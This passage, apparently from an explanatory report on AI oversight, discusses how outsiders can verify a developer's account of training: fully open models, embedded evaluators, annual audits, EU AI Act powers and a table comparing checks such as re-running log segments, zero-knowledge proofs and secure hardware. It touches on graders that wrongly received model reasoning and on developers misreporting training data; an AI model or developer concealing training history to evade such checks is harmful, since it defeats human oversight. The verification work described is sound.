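With these materials, anyone can use the methods above without asking permission. A university with a modest number of GPUs could repeat the training between two Pythia checkpoints, usually less than 1% of the full run. This kind of access also let outsiders find the copied ZebraLogic questions in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data.

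Publishing a training corpus lets outsiders check it, but someone still has to do the checking, and the search for reworded questions covered only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. A developer could also publish a corpus different from the one it used, and readers would not know unless someone repeated part of the training.

Few companies will accept this degree of openness for their best models, for the commercial, legal and security reasons given earlier. Fully open models are therefore most useful for testing the methods. For instance, researchers can plant a false segment in a public log and see which verifiers find it.

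### People inside the company

Instead of publishing how it trained a closed model, a developer can give a few outsiders access under a confidentiality agreement. How much they can verify depends more on which files they can open than on where they work. An evaluator who works in the developer's office but receives only the finished model can run the same tests as a customer, perhaps with fewer restrictions. To check how the developer trained the model, the evaluator needs data manifests, checkpoints, samples of what graders received, and logs of who changed what.

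Recent investigations gave outsiders some of this, but the developer decided how much. OpenAI set the limits when outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face and when Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a training run as it happens, which would be much better than reconstructing it afterwards. But they would need the training records as well as the models, and a promise to embed evaluators does not by itself include those records.

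Law can make access less dependent on companies' goodwill. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but how much they reveal about training history will depend on what the auditors have to examine. If auditors only check whether a company follows its own written safety policy, they may never need to open a training log, unless the policy makes promises about training. Annual audits are also infrequent for companies that release several models a year. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to a model, including its source code. The source code would show what a grader was supposed to receive, but the experts would need logs from the training run to find out what it actually received.

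| Check | What a pass can establish | Whom the outsider must trust | What the developer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running random segments | Most of the log describes real training | The verifier | Data, weights and code, to the verifier |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The declared calculation used the committed data | The mathematics and the proof software | Little beyond the claim itself |
| Secure hardware | A particular program ran on particular inputs | The chip's maker and anyone who can handle the machine | Hashes and the program's output |
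| Fully open model | Whatever people have searched or repeated | Nobody in particular | Everything |
| Auditor with inside access | The records the auditor saw support the developer's account | The auditor, and the developer not to withhold records | Whatever the agreement allows, to the auditor |

The technical methods check whether the developer carried out the training it declared, not whether that training was a good idea. Anthropic's accidental exposure of reasoning would probably have passed all of them, because the machines ran the faulty reward code exactly as written. A person who read a hundred inputs to that code would very likely have noticed the error.

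A human auditor can recognise a badly designed grader but cannot tell by inspecting a checkpoint whether it came from the logged training run. An auditor with inside access could check both by choosing 30 random segments of the run for the developer to re-run and 100 random grader inputs to read. The developer can't prepare clean samples in advance if it doesn't control the re-run and can't substitute other records once it knows the selection. The auditor's contract, or the law requiring the audit, would need to include the right to make that selection.
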